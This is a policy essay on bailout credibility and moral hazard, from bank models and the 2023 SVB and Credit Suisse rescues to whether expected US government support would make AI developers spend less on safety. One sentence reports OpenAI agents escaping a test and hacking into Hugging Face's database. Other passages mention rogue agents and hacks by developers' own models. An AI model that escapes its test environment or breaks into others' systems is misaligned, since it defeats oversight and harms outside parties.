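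In their banking example, a banker borrows 1 and invests it in a project that pays *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort *e* makes success more likely. If the project fails, the government repays lenders a share of their money, which is π<sub>c</sub> under a committed policymaker and π<sub>o</sub> under an opportunist. The banker chooses the effort at which

$$v'(e)=p'(e)\,\bigl[R-\rho\,\pi_c-(1-\rho)\,\pi_o\bigr]$$

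where *p′(e)* is how much a little more effort adds to the chance of success and *v′(e)* is what that effort costs. The larger the rescue that lenders expect, the less the banker works.

Suppose that success pays 1.715, *p(e)* is the square root of *e*, and *v(e)* is half the square of *e*. If lenders expect the government to repay 87 cents of each dollar after a failure, the project succeeds 75 percent of the time. If they expect 49 cents, it succeeds 85 percent of the time, and if they expect nothing, 95 percent. Raising the success rate from 75 to 85 percent requires expected repayment to fall by 38 cents, while raising it from 85 to 95 percent requires a fall of 49 cents. A small improvement in reputation therefore does the most good when the reputation is poor. So society is better off if firms remain unsure about the policymaker than if they find out, because discovering an opportunist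 reduces care by more than discovering a committed policymaker increases it.

A strict rule can therefore do harm by exposing an opportunist. Suppose that, in the base example, keeping firms unsure which kind of policymaker they face is worth 15 billion dollars to the government. Obeying a rule that forbids all bailouts would cost an opportunist 60 billion, so he breaks it and firms learn that he is an opportunist. If the rule allows a rescue but makes lenders bear part of the loss, and this costs only 10 billion more than a full rescue, he obeys it. Firms then remain unsure, and their lenders expect to lose something. Dovis and Kirpalani conclude that when reputation is poor, the best rule is the strictest one that an opportunist would follow. They point out that the Dodd-Frank Act did the opposite by imposing very strict rules soon after the rescues of 2008 had damaged regulators' reputation.

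They favour a strict rule when the policymaker's reputation is already high, because firms expect the policymaker to follow it. They also find that vague rules help only in this case. One apparent lapse does not ruin a good reputation if nobody can be certain that the rule was broken. A policymaker with a poor reputation needs a clear rule, because an opportunist will follow it for fear of being seen to break it. This is a problem for constructive ambiguity, which appeals most to authorities whose promises firms already doubt.

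The argument for leniency depends on how firms react to a broken promise. Dovis and Kirpalani derive it by repeating their model a fixed number of times and then letting that number grow. If the model instead repeats without end, and a single breach would make firms expect the worst for ever, the best outcome includes a strict rule whatever the policymaker's reputation. Firms would have to agree on that reaction, and the American authorities' record since 1984 gives them many precedents to choose from.

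Reputation plays a different role in *Time-Consistent Bailout Plans* (Pastén, 2011), which repeats Farhi and Tirole's model over many generations of firms. In that model, a promise of no bailout fails only when firms expect more help than the authority has announced. Pastén finds that a patient authority can announce a limit on its help and keep to it even if firms expect more. The limit may still be well above zero. But a small tightening makes a still tighter limit possible, because an authority with a better plan has more to lose by abandoning it.

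### Making failure cheaper

Bail-in covers a failing bank's losses by writing down its creditors' claims or converting them into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 80, bonds of 12 that the authorities may convert, and shareholders' equity of 8. If it loses 15, its assets fall to 85 and the shareholders lose everything. The authorities then convert the bonds into shares, and the bondholders, who were owed 12, own a bank worth 5. Depositors are safe, the bank can open the next morning, and the government has spent nothing.

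Like limits on debt and size, bail-in removes the temptation to rescue a bank if it makes the bank's failure cheaper than a bailout, and lenders then charge for risk again. It has the advantage of letting banks keep borrowing, provided that enough of their debt can absorb losses.

A bail-in that converts most of a bank's bonds may also lead depositors to conclude that the bank's losses are worse than they had thought, and lenders to similar banks may withdraw their money before the same thing happens to them. An authority that fears this reaction will convert too little, which leaves the bank weak. The problem is worse in a general crisis, because other financial firms often hold the bank's bonds.

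Regulators also require large banks to have plans for winding themselves down, often called living wills. A plan lists what to sell, what to keep running and how to pay for it, so that officials do not have to work this out over a weekend. But a plan makes a refusal credible only if following it is better than everything else the authorities could do at the time, including a publicly supported sale of the bank to a rival.

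Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, report that banks' capital requirements have roughly doubled since the financial crisis and that regulators and markets consider banks much safer. But ten years of work had not produced agreement on whether governments could wind down large banks in a crisis. Philippon and Wang accept that no government will let several large banks fail together, so they look to discipline banks through how the government divides its support among them.

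### Harsh terms and stigma

A rescuer can accept that it will always step in, but attach a penalty to the rescue. A heavy enough penalty keeps the owners careful even when they are sure of a rescue. This assumes that the firm takes the help when it needs it.

In *Bailout Stigma*, Che, Choe and Rhee (2022) study why firms refuse bailouts. In their model, each firm has assets whose quality only it knows, and must sell some in each of two periods to pay for a profitable project. The government offers to buy assets in the first period, and everyone can see which firms accept.

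Suppose firms' assets are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A project costs 30 and yields a gain of 20. Without help, the market freezes, because buyers who cannot tell good assets from bad will pay only 20. The government then offers 35. If every firm with assets worth up to 55 accepted, buyers in the second period would know that these firms had poor assets and would again offer them too little to pay for a project. Firms that had refused could sell for 75. A firm with assets worth 50 would therefore gain 5 from taking the government's offer and 45 from refusing it and passing for a stronger firm. It and many others refuse, so the offer attracts far fewer firms than the government intended.

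Che and colleagues find that a stingy offer can freeze the market more severely than if the government had done nothing, because some strong firms take the money and then stay out of the market in the second period to avoid the stigma. A generous offer attracts most of the weak firms, so firms that refuse it give convincing evidence of their strength and can raise money later. The government may therefore have to pay more than would otherwise be best, which conflicts with Bagehot's advice to lend at a high rate of interest.

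Some firms behaved this way in 2008 and 2009. Ford refused a rescue loan and presented itself as the healthiest of Detroit's carmakers. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was eager to repay the government's money, which he called a "scarlet letter". Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had initially made the nine largest banks take the money so that nobody could infer weakness from accepting it. The terms were also generous, since the government paid $125 billion for assets worth between $86 billion and $109 billion.

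The model leaves out moral hazard, so it includes the drawbacks of harsh terms but not their benefits. An authority that wants both discipline and prompt help can impose the rescue instead of offering it. A bank that has no choice reveals nothing by accepting, so the authority can make the terms as harsh as it likes. The German banks that became safer after the authorities forced capital on them are consistent with this idea. However, supervisors who impose a rescue have to recognise the trouble before the bank admits to it.

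### Promising value to survivors

Promising to reward banks that survive does not require refusing to rescue those that fail. *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (Zaretski, 2025) studies such transfers, which are not bailouts in the usual sense because they go to banks that are still in business.

Bankers in his model can run off with a fraction θ of their bank's assets. Depositors will lend only if the bank's future is worth more to its owners than what they could take, or

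$$v\ge\theta A$$

where *v* is the value of the bank's future and *A* the value of its assets. If θ is 20 percent and the future is worth 10, the bank can hold assets of 50. If bad news reduces the value of its future to 8, it can hold only 40 and has to cut its lending. When all banks do this together, there is a crisis. A promise of future transfers that adds 2 to the value of surviving keeps the limit at 50. The money comes from the banks that will enter the business later, which start with less.

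Under the best policy, which also taxes and subsidizes banks' borrowing and lending, this limit restricts banks about a tenth as often as without regulation. Households gain the equivalent of a permanent rise in consumption of up to 0.75 percent. Each surviving bank receives the same amount regardless of its past behavior, so no bank can increase its share by taking risks.

Zaretski describes the transfers as time consistent, but they achieve more if the government can commit. A government that cannot commit has little control over how future wealth is divided between old and new banks, and has to rely mainly on the taxes. The model is also of little use for studying careless banks, because its bankers leave the business at random. In the model, a more valuable future makes depositors willing to lend. The model does not show that it would also make a banker choose safer loans, though Levy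 Yeyati and Cordella's value effect suggests that it might.

### Let the worst one fail

Philippon and Wang's proposal rewards some survivors at the expense of others. They assume that a government in a crisis cares about the total capital of the banking system, because a strong bank can take over a weak one's customers. The government therefore cannot stop itself from adding enough money to bring the total up to what the economy needs. But it does not care which bank gets the money. With two banks and total support of *M*, it can promise

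$$\text{better performer: }\ \frac{M}{2}+\Delta,\qquad\text{worse performer: }\ \frac{M}{2}-\Delta$$

Suppose the two banks together need 20 billion dollars of capital to go on lending after a crisis. A careful bank comes out of the crisis with 6 and a reckless one with 2, and the government makes up the difference. If the banks behave alike, chance decides which of them performs slightly better. With Δ set at 2, each bank ends up with the following capital, in billions of dollars:

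| | Equal shares | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 each | 12 and 8 |
| One careful, one reckless | 12 for the careful bank, 8 for the reckless one | 14 for the careful bank, 6 for the reckless one |
| Both reckless | 10 each | 12 and 8 |

Suppose a crisis comes one year in ten, and recklessness earns a bank an extra 0.3 billion in each of the other nine, or 0.27 billion a year on average. Without support, recklessness would cost the bank 4 billion in a crisis, or an average of 0.4 billion a year, so it would be careful. If the government divides its support equally between the two banks, a reckless bank loses only 2 billion, because its extra losses increase total support and it receives half of the increase. That averages 0.2 billion a year, less than it gains, so the bank is reckless. In the tournament, a bank that turns reckless loses an average of 4 billion in a crisis,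 whatever its rival does, so it is as careful as it would be if nobody expected a bailout.

Suppose one bank has been careful and the other reckless, and the system needs 12 billion. The government has promised to give 8 billion to the careful bank and 4 billion to the reckless one. It has no reason to break this promise when the crisis comes, because giving each bank 6 billion would cost the same and leave the system with the same 20 billion. By contrast, keeping a promise to refuse a bailout in the base example costs 60 billion.

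Each bank's support has to depend on how it performs relative to the others. An earlier version of Philippon and Wang's paper shows that if support depends only on a bank's own results, no credible scheme can stop all of them from taking as much risk as possible. With more than two banks, the government could give more support to those that perform better than the median bank and less to those that perform worse. Acharya and Yorulmazer's subsidy for surviving banks that buy failed rivals is similar.

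The tournament also reverses some familiar arguments. Taking public money becomes a sign of strength, so stigma is less of a problem. Ample government funds usually worsen moral hazard, but here they reduce it. If the government cannot take money from a weak bank, the worst it can do is give that bank nothing, so a larger total lets it widen the gap between winner and loser.

Credibility is weaker if the government cares which bank gets the money. Philippon and Wang call a bank "too-specific-to-fail" if others cannot easily replace it, for instance because it knows its local borrowers well. The government then wants to repair each bank separately, and the tournament works only if the government has at least some power to commit. They suggest that the winners could provide that power. The government may be unable to commit to punishing weak banks, but strong banks can object if it tries to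 take back the support it promised them. The first-best level of safety is then possible again, though the bailouts are larger.

Connections between banks can also undermine the scheme. If money given to one bank passes to the banks it owes, the cheapest policy is to save the most connected bank first. That bank is sure of a rescue, so it has no reason to be careful. Philippon and Wang would therefore restrict what a rescued bank can do with public money.

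A stronger bank can absorb the worst one, which wipes out the failed bank's owners. The government will choose this merger as long as it costs less than a rescue. If the merger costs even slightly more, the government rescues the bank instead, and in the model the banks go back to taking too much risk. A merger also leaves one fewer bank in the next tournament.

Even in the simplest version, the government is indifferent between keeping and breaking its promise once the crisis has come. A little lobbying by the loser could therefore change the result, unless the winner lobbies just as hard.

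### The United States in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were the 16th and 29th largest American banks, with about $209 billion and $110 billion in assets. Few people had thought either was too big to fail. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that their assets grew by 198 and 134 percent between 2019 and 2021, while the median for similar banks was 33 percent. At the end of 2021, about four-fifths of their deposits were above the insured limit. The holders of these deposits had strong reason to watch the banks, but the banks still grew quickly.

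The authorities needed about two days to invoke the systemic risk exception. Both boards, the Treasury Secretary and the President had a part in the decision, but their vetoes did not restrain them because they all feared that depositors would run from other banks. GAO found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the following week and then stabilised. It concluded that the decision probably helped, though nobody knows what would have happened without it.

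The FDIC estimated that protecting uninsured depositors would cost $16.7 billion, or about 7 cents per dollar of the roughly $231 billion in uninsured deposits that the two banks had held in 2022. Depositors who remained when the banks failed would have lost a larger share, because others had already withdrawn. The authorities could probably have imposed losses of this size on depositors in quiet times, but they would not accept the risk that depositors elsewhere would panic.

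On the same day, the Fed used section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year so they could pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss. The Treasury pledged $25 billion to protect the Fed against losses. By 19 April the programme had lent about $74 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. The programme complied with the ban on single-firm rescues because it was open to banks in general. The ban determined how the Fed lent, but did not stop it from supporting the banking system over a weekend.

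The laws did affect who was saved. Dodd-Frank had confined the exception to closed banks, so the FDIC could not use it to keep these two open, as it had used it for Citigroup. Owners and some debtholders were not protected, so such debtholders still have a reason to watch other banks. Large depositors have less reason to do so than before and, as in the 1980s, may prefer banks large enough for the authorities to make another exception.

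The FDIC covered its loss with a special charge on 110 banks that each had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits. These banks were among those that would have suffered most from a wider run. But the charge made surviving banks pay for the failures of others, whereas Zaretski's transfers and the tournament would have rewarded them. If banks had insured all these deposits beforehand, the two that failed would have contributed to the cost.

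Congress has since required more disclosure but has not taken away the power to make exceptions. Section 905 of Public Law 119-101 requires a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank, and widens GAO's review whenever the authorities invoke the exception. The House had passed similar requirements in the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*. These reports can embarrass a careless supervisor and may make officials slower to use the exception. But they come after the rescue, and do little to deter officials when the alternative looks like a general run.

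### Switzerland in March 2023

A week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Credit Suisse, one of two Swiss banks that regulators classed as globally important, was running out of money. Wenger (2025) recounts in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* that an emergency loan from the Swiss National Bank was not enough, and that the finance minister, the financial regulator and the central bank pushed through a takeover by Credit Suisse's larger rival, UBS. Swissinfo's *Parliamentary inquiry on Credit Suisse collapse blames mismanagement* reports that the authorities kept Credit Suisse solvent from 15 March until they announced the takeover on 19 March.

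Switzerland had special laws for banks that were too big to fail, and the authorities had a plan to restructure Credit Suisse by bailing in its bondholders. They instead chose the takeover, backed by public guarantees. The parliamentary committee that investigated the collapse published its report in December 2024. It blamed the bank's managers and credited the authorities with preventing a global crisis, but criticised the emergency planning for concentrating too much on Switzerland when Credit Suisse did business all over the world. A bail-in would have affected investors and subsidiaries in many countries while markets were already nervous. The plan had probably made failure less damaging than it would have been in 2008, but the takeover still looked safer than a bail-in.

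The authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of a class of Credit Suisse bonds meant to absorb losses in a crisis. The bank's shareholders, who would normally lose everything before creditors lose anything, received about 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares. They had still lost most of their investment, but a rescue that pays owners while some creditors get nothing weakens the expectation that owners bear losses first.

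The takeover resembles the outcome of Philippon and Wang's tournament, because the stronger bank received public support and absorbed the weaker one. Nobody had announced the contest beforehand, so it could not have made either bank more careful. The state's rescue of UBS in 2008 is also evidence against the idea that Swiss rescues reward prudence.

The inquiry found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis and that their use of emergency law was lawful (The Swiss Times, *Parliamentary committee calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger*, 2024). The committee wanted a more international approach to the rules, more effective requirements for important banks and clearer coordination between the authorities, among other improvements (Swiss Parliament, 2024). The government replied that the inquiry largely confirmed the measures it was already planning (Swiss Federal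 Council, *Federal Council issues opinion on report of Parliamentary Investigation Committee*, 2024).

Switzerland now has only one globally important bank, UBS. If it fails, no other Swiss bank will be large enough to take it over. The authorities will need a foreign buyer or a great deal of public money, unless they can carry out the kind of bail-in they avoided in 2023.

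## What AI companies have been told about public support

AI developers have no deposit insurance, no special law for winding them up and no past rescues to go by. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals therefore have to judge what support to expect from the American government by what officials have said since late 2025 and what they did when AI shares fell in November 2026.

### The "backstop" remark

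The public argument began with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a podcast that when something gets "sufficiently huge", the "federal government is kind of the insurer of the last resort". On 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that OpenAI wanted a government "backstop". She soon withdrew the remark and said she had worded it clumsily (Albergotti, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, 2025).

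On 6 November David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had "at least 5 major frontier model companies" (firms that build the most capable AI systems) and that "If one fails, others will take its place." Altman posted the same day that "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* also quotes him as writing, "If we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail." On 7 November unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

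None of these statements is binding, but Sacks gave a reason as well as a promise, and the reason might still hold after a failure. In the earlier two-firm example, even a government that has promised nothing lets one firm fail if the other survives to take over, but it rescues them if both fail. Sacks addressed only the first case, in which one firm fails while its rivals stay healthy.

### Five kinds of support

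In his post, Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but favoured government loan guarantees for building chip factories in America. His distinction shows why it helps to be specific about support, since at least five kinds are possible and they benefit different people.

| Support | What the government does | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue from insolvency | Pays, lends or buys shares so that a failing firm can meet its debts | Lenders, and sometimes owners |
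| Loan guarantee | Promises in advance to repay lenders if the borrower cannot | The borrower, through cheaper credit |
| Limit on liability | Caps what victims can recover or what regulators can impose | Owners, and lenders if the claims would have ruined the firm |
| Emergency response | Contains the damage and helps victims after an accident | The public, and the developer if nobody sends it the bill |
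| Continued contracts | Keeps buying the firm's services | The firm, while the contracts last |

Officials have not always repeated the flat refusal of 2025 when discussion has come close to the question of rescuing insolvent companies. During a fall in technology shares in October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*. On 2 November, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, acknowledged that some companies might have very large debts. He said richer firms in the industry could buy a troubled company or give it money, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026) reports in *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”*. Both men were saying that no company would need a government rescue, which leaves open what they would do if one did.

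Loan guarantees for chip factories would help OpenAI get chips, but its own lenders would still lose their money if it failed. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, made AI borrowing easier by exempting some data-centre debt from rules on packaging loans and selling them to investors. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call such measures a "covert bailout", Cheryl Block's term for help that hides its purpose and its beneficiaries. They also apply the term to a bill the Senate passed in November to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres. This is a loose use of "bailout", because these measures help sound firms as much as failing ones and commit nobody to repaying a failed firm's lenders. Investors may still read them as a sign of what the government would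 do in a crisis.

The government has changed direction on liability. In September 2026 Bessent complained that AI companies were warning of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government to take over their liability. He said the government would not become their "liability shield" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October a White House task force on AI warned developers to report and deal with security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November officials from the same task force urged agencies to limit penalties instead, as the Chinese site 金融界 (2026) reports in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件*.

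The November advice is much narrower than a liability shield because it concerns penalties from regulators, not lawsuits by victims. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes it as at least 12 months of flexibility from regulators for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith. Many of the companies it would help are targets of AI-driven attacks, although Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer believe it would protect developers from having to pay for hacks by their own models.

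AI developers might escape some claims even without a liability shield. The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing American law covers AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Eastland expects fights over who pays (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

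Emergency response is the support that an AI developer can most safely count on. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, another AI company. The same month the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). If an AI system disabled a power grid, the government would help restore power whatever it had said beforehand, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example builds levees once people live on the flood plain. But it could still let the developer go bankrupt. Bessent called the Hugging Face incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

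Government contracts bring in money but are easy to lose. A contract at a fair price is not a bailout, though officials could bail out a struggling supplier by overpaying it. They can also act against a supplier. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on an Anthropic model and later lifted them. In September Trump mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and the two had dinner later that month.

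### Shares for the government

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion according to Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. OpenAI had reportedly first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, well before Friar mentioned a backstop.

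In an interview that *TIME* published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

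A stake that OpenAI gave the government while the company was healthy would be a little like an insurance premium, except that the government would not be promising any cover. The stake would not discourage risk, because it would take 5 percent of both the owners' gains and their losses. The owners in the base example would still turn reckless once they put the chance of a bailout above 37.5 percent, and the stake might make them think a bailout more likely. A government that owned shares would lose money in any rescue that wiped out the shareholders, so it would have a reason to treat them more gently. Ministers might also be embarrassed if a public investment of $42.6 billion became worthless.

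### Ties between AI companies

Sacks and Hassett both assumed that some firms would be healthy enough to replace or buy one that failed, which is less likely if the firms' finances are tied together. Hassett himself said that the richer firms own shares and debt of the companies they might buy, according to 东方财富网, so a failure would cost them money just when their help was needed.

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, invests in companies that buy its chips. If one of these companies failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment. Other large technology companies may have little cash to spare. Ruberry reports that Meta's shares plunged in October 2026 after the company began to spend more cash than it brought in.

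### What Washington did about Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and the wider market fell with them. By the end of the following week, the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, had lost all its gains for the year, according to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026). Nvidia's chairman had publicly ruled out Huang's return, but the board reinstated him on 23 November.

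*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report by Huamani and Madhani (2026), quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia confirmed that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and had relied on it in concluding that Huang posed no risk to national security (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Vice President JD Vance had also worked to get the board a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Trump said the fall in the share price had made the directors easier to persuade than they would have been a week and a half earlier (Stanciuc (2026), *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*).

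Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 31 percent that day. Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's one-man board*, calls the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry" and says that Trump considered Huang's return essential to restoring confidence in the industry. Nvidia was not failing and the government put up no money, so this was not a bailout in the usual sense, and it is weak evidence of whether the government would spend tens of billions of dollars on an insolvent developer. But the intervention came only a month after the Treasury Secretary had dismissed the idea of systemic risk, and it suggests that a fall in AI shares can prompt the White House to act within days.

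### Would the government rescue a developer?

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht gives three reasons why OpenAI might seem too big to fail. The stock market has risen on hopes for AI, and a president who takes pride in share prices would not want a crash. OpenAI has also made deals with so many companies and foreign governments that many powerful people would ask for it to be saved. And the United States wants its own firms to lead in a technology with military and economic value. That last motive led Britain to support the East India Company in the 1770s and the United States to rescue the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks public money is the "natural endpoint" of the argument that winning a race with China is a matter of survival.

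Leicht nevertheless doubts that a bailout was ever likely. The carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, whereas OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California. A crash would also weaken the strategic argument for a bailout, because voters would ask why such an important technology had not earned the money its makers forecast. Finally, much of the planned spending is on things nobody has built yet, and other firms could use the data centres and chips. Albergotti says other firms could also take on the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the employees said they would leave for Microsoft.

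Other firms can use a failed developer's equipment only if they can afford to buy it. If several developers fail together, their data centres come up for sale when few companies have the money to buy them, and lenders take heavy losses even though the machines still work. Leicht himself finds it difficult to see how OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry survived. The argument that other firms can replace a failed developer is therefore a good reason not to rescue a small one that made its own mistakes, but a poor reason to refuse a rescue in a general crash.

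Public hostility is the other obstacle. *TIME* cited polling in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres, and prominent Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have come out against AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the party could build a lasting majority by refusing to save the industry. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project asks Democrats to rule out public funds in advance under any circumstances. A House resolution against AI bailouts has a similar aim.

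The 2008 rescues were also unpopular, but they went ahead. Public hostility is more likely to block help that needs a vote in Congress than help that officials can arrange over a weekend. Dodd-Frank limits keep the Fed from setting up a loan programme for OpenAI alone, but the Fed could still support the whole bond market if many borrowers were in trouble.

### Ambiguity or inconsistency

American officials' signals about rescuing AI companies are better described as inconsistent than as constructively ambiguous. Constructive ambiguity is deliberate, and no American official seems to have defended vagueness about such rescues as Corrigan did for banks. The statements of November 2025 were flat refusals, and later shifts followed events such as the alarm over runaway agents and the fall in share prices. Officials were also answering different questions. Bessent's refusal of a liability shield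 and Trump's interest in owning shares do not contradict each other, and neither settles what would happen if a developer ran out of money.

Vagueness about bailouts might not restrain AI companies even if it were deliberate. With large banks, it was meant to lower expectations, because they were fairly sure of a rescue. AI developers have no such history, so doubt about the government's intentions can raise their hopes instead. Leicht argues that OpenAI benefited from the impression that it might be saved, because this reassured investors, and that the public refusal in 2025 took away this "helpful ambiguity".

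A developer in December 2026 could reasonably expect no rescue if it got into trouble alone, but have some hope of one if it failed in a general crash. Suppose the owners in the base example put the chance of a bailout at 10 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second. If a third of the failures they fear would come in a general crash, their overall chance of a bailout is 30 percent, and they stay careful. If half would, it is 40 percent, which is enough to make them reckless.

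## Whether an expected backstop would make AI developers less careful

The evidence from banks concerns only financial risk, such as the risk to lenders' and shareholders' money when a firm borrows too much. An AI developer can also create safety risk, the chance that training or releasing a dangerous system causes serious harm to other people. Whether the evidence also applies to safety risk depends largely on which events the developer expects the government to pay for.

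### A crash or an accident

The government might support AI companies after a market crash, when they cannot repay their debts because sales have disappointed or investors have lost confidence. It might also support a developer after an accident, when its AI system has done serious harm and it faces claims it cannot pay. Only support after an accident directly insures developers against safety risk. A developer that expects help in a crash but not after an accident still stands to lose everything if its system causes a disaster.

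American debate about AI bailouts has mostly concerned market crashes. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* recounts Friar's "backstop" remark, which was about financing data centres and chips. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Altman denied wanting a bailout and opposed public money for companies that "make bad business decisions or otherwise lose in the market". Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare to refuse help if the market collapses.

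In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Tyler Cowen pointed out that the government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies against accidents too. Altman called the government the insurer of last resort, but his examples were financial crises and badly run insurance companies. He added that he did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. He did not make clear whether he expected the government to help a developer whose system had caused a disaster.

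An accident could also set off a crash. The fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026 began with one man's resignation and spread to the wider market, so a disaster at one leading developer could plausibly frighten investors in all the leading developers. If the Federal Reserve then supported the whole bond market, the company that caused the disaster would get some of the benefit. Even a developer that expects help only in a crash may therefore have some cover against its own accidents.

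### How much a developer would spend on safety

This illustration uses invented numbers and is separate from the base example. If a developer spends *x* billion dollars on safety, the chance that its system causes a disaster is 0.1·*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The chance is 10 percent with no spending and 3.7 percent after the first billion, and each further billion cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. A disaster would do 500 billion dollars of harm, and the developer has 100 billion in assets.

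If the firm would lose *L* billion in a disaster, it chooses *x* to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

$$x + L\cdot 0.1\,e^{-x}$$

The developer keeps spending until another billion dollars would reduce its expected loss by only a billion. At that point it accepts an accident chance of 1/*L*, which gets smaller as the amount it stands to lose grows. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

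| | Loss counted | Safety spending | Accident chance | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 500 | 3.9 | 0.2% | 1 | 4.9 |
| Firm that can lose only its assets | 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 5 | 7.3 |
| Firm that expects half its own loss covered | 50 | 1.6 | 2% | 10 | 11.6 |

The firm in the middle row is judgment-proof: it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Even without a promised backstop, it accepts an accident chance five times the best one. With the backstop, it spends about 0.7 billion less on safety, which doubles its accident chance and adds 5 billion to the expected harm.

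The firm behaves the same whether it is sure the government will cover half its loss or sees an even chance that the government will cover all of it. A law capping its liability at 50 billion would have the same effect, while a cap of 100 billion would change nothing. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, argued similarly in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that a firm's ability to pay already limits what it can lose, so a cap on liability may not create the moral hazard it appears to.

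If a backstop pays only in a market crash, the firm would still accept no more than a 1 percent risk of an accident, because an accident would still cost it 100 billion. The backstop might even make the firm more careful. If protection from crashes made the firm worth 125 billion to its owners, and an accident would destroy all of that, the firm would accept only a 0.8 percent risk. This value effect appears in some models of banks. But if an accident had an even chance of causing a crash in which the government would cover the firm's whole loss, the firm would accept a 2 percent risk.

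Real developers do not know how much safety a billion dollars buys. The illustration shows the direction of the effect and why its size depends on what the firm had to lose in the first place.

### Charity hazard

Charity hazard is moral hazard that comes from expecting free public relief after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether it could arise among companies building the most advanced AI. Trout argues for mandatory insurance, which Trout's employer might sell, but reports that this employer did not fund the research.

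Trout gives two necessary conditions. An AI disaster must be large enough to make the government respond to the emergency, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up afterwards. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the disasters they warn of, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons or AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. The second seems to Trout more and more likely to hold, because administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital.

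The second condition, however, concerns the industry, and a government can value an industry without valuing every firm in it. If rivals can take a failed developer's place, as Sacks argued they can, the government could let the company that caused an accident fail and help the others take over its customers. That company can count on rescue only if it is hard to replace or the accident has also damaged its rivals.

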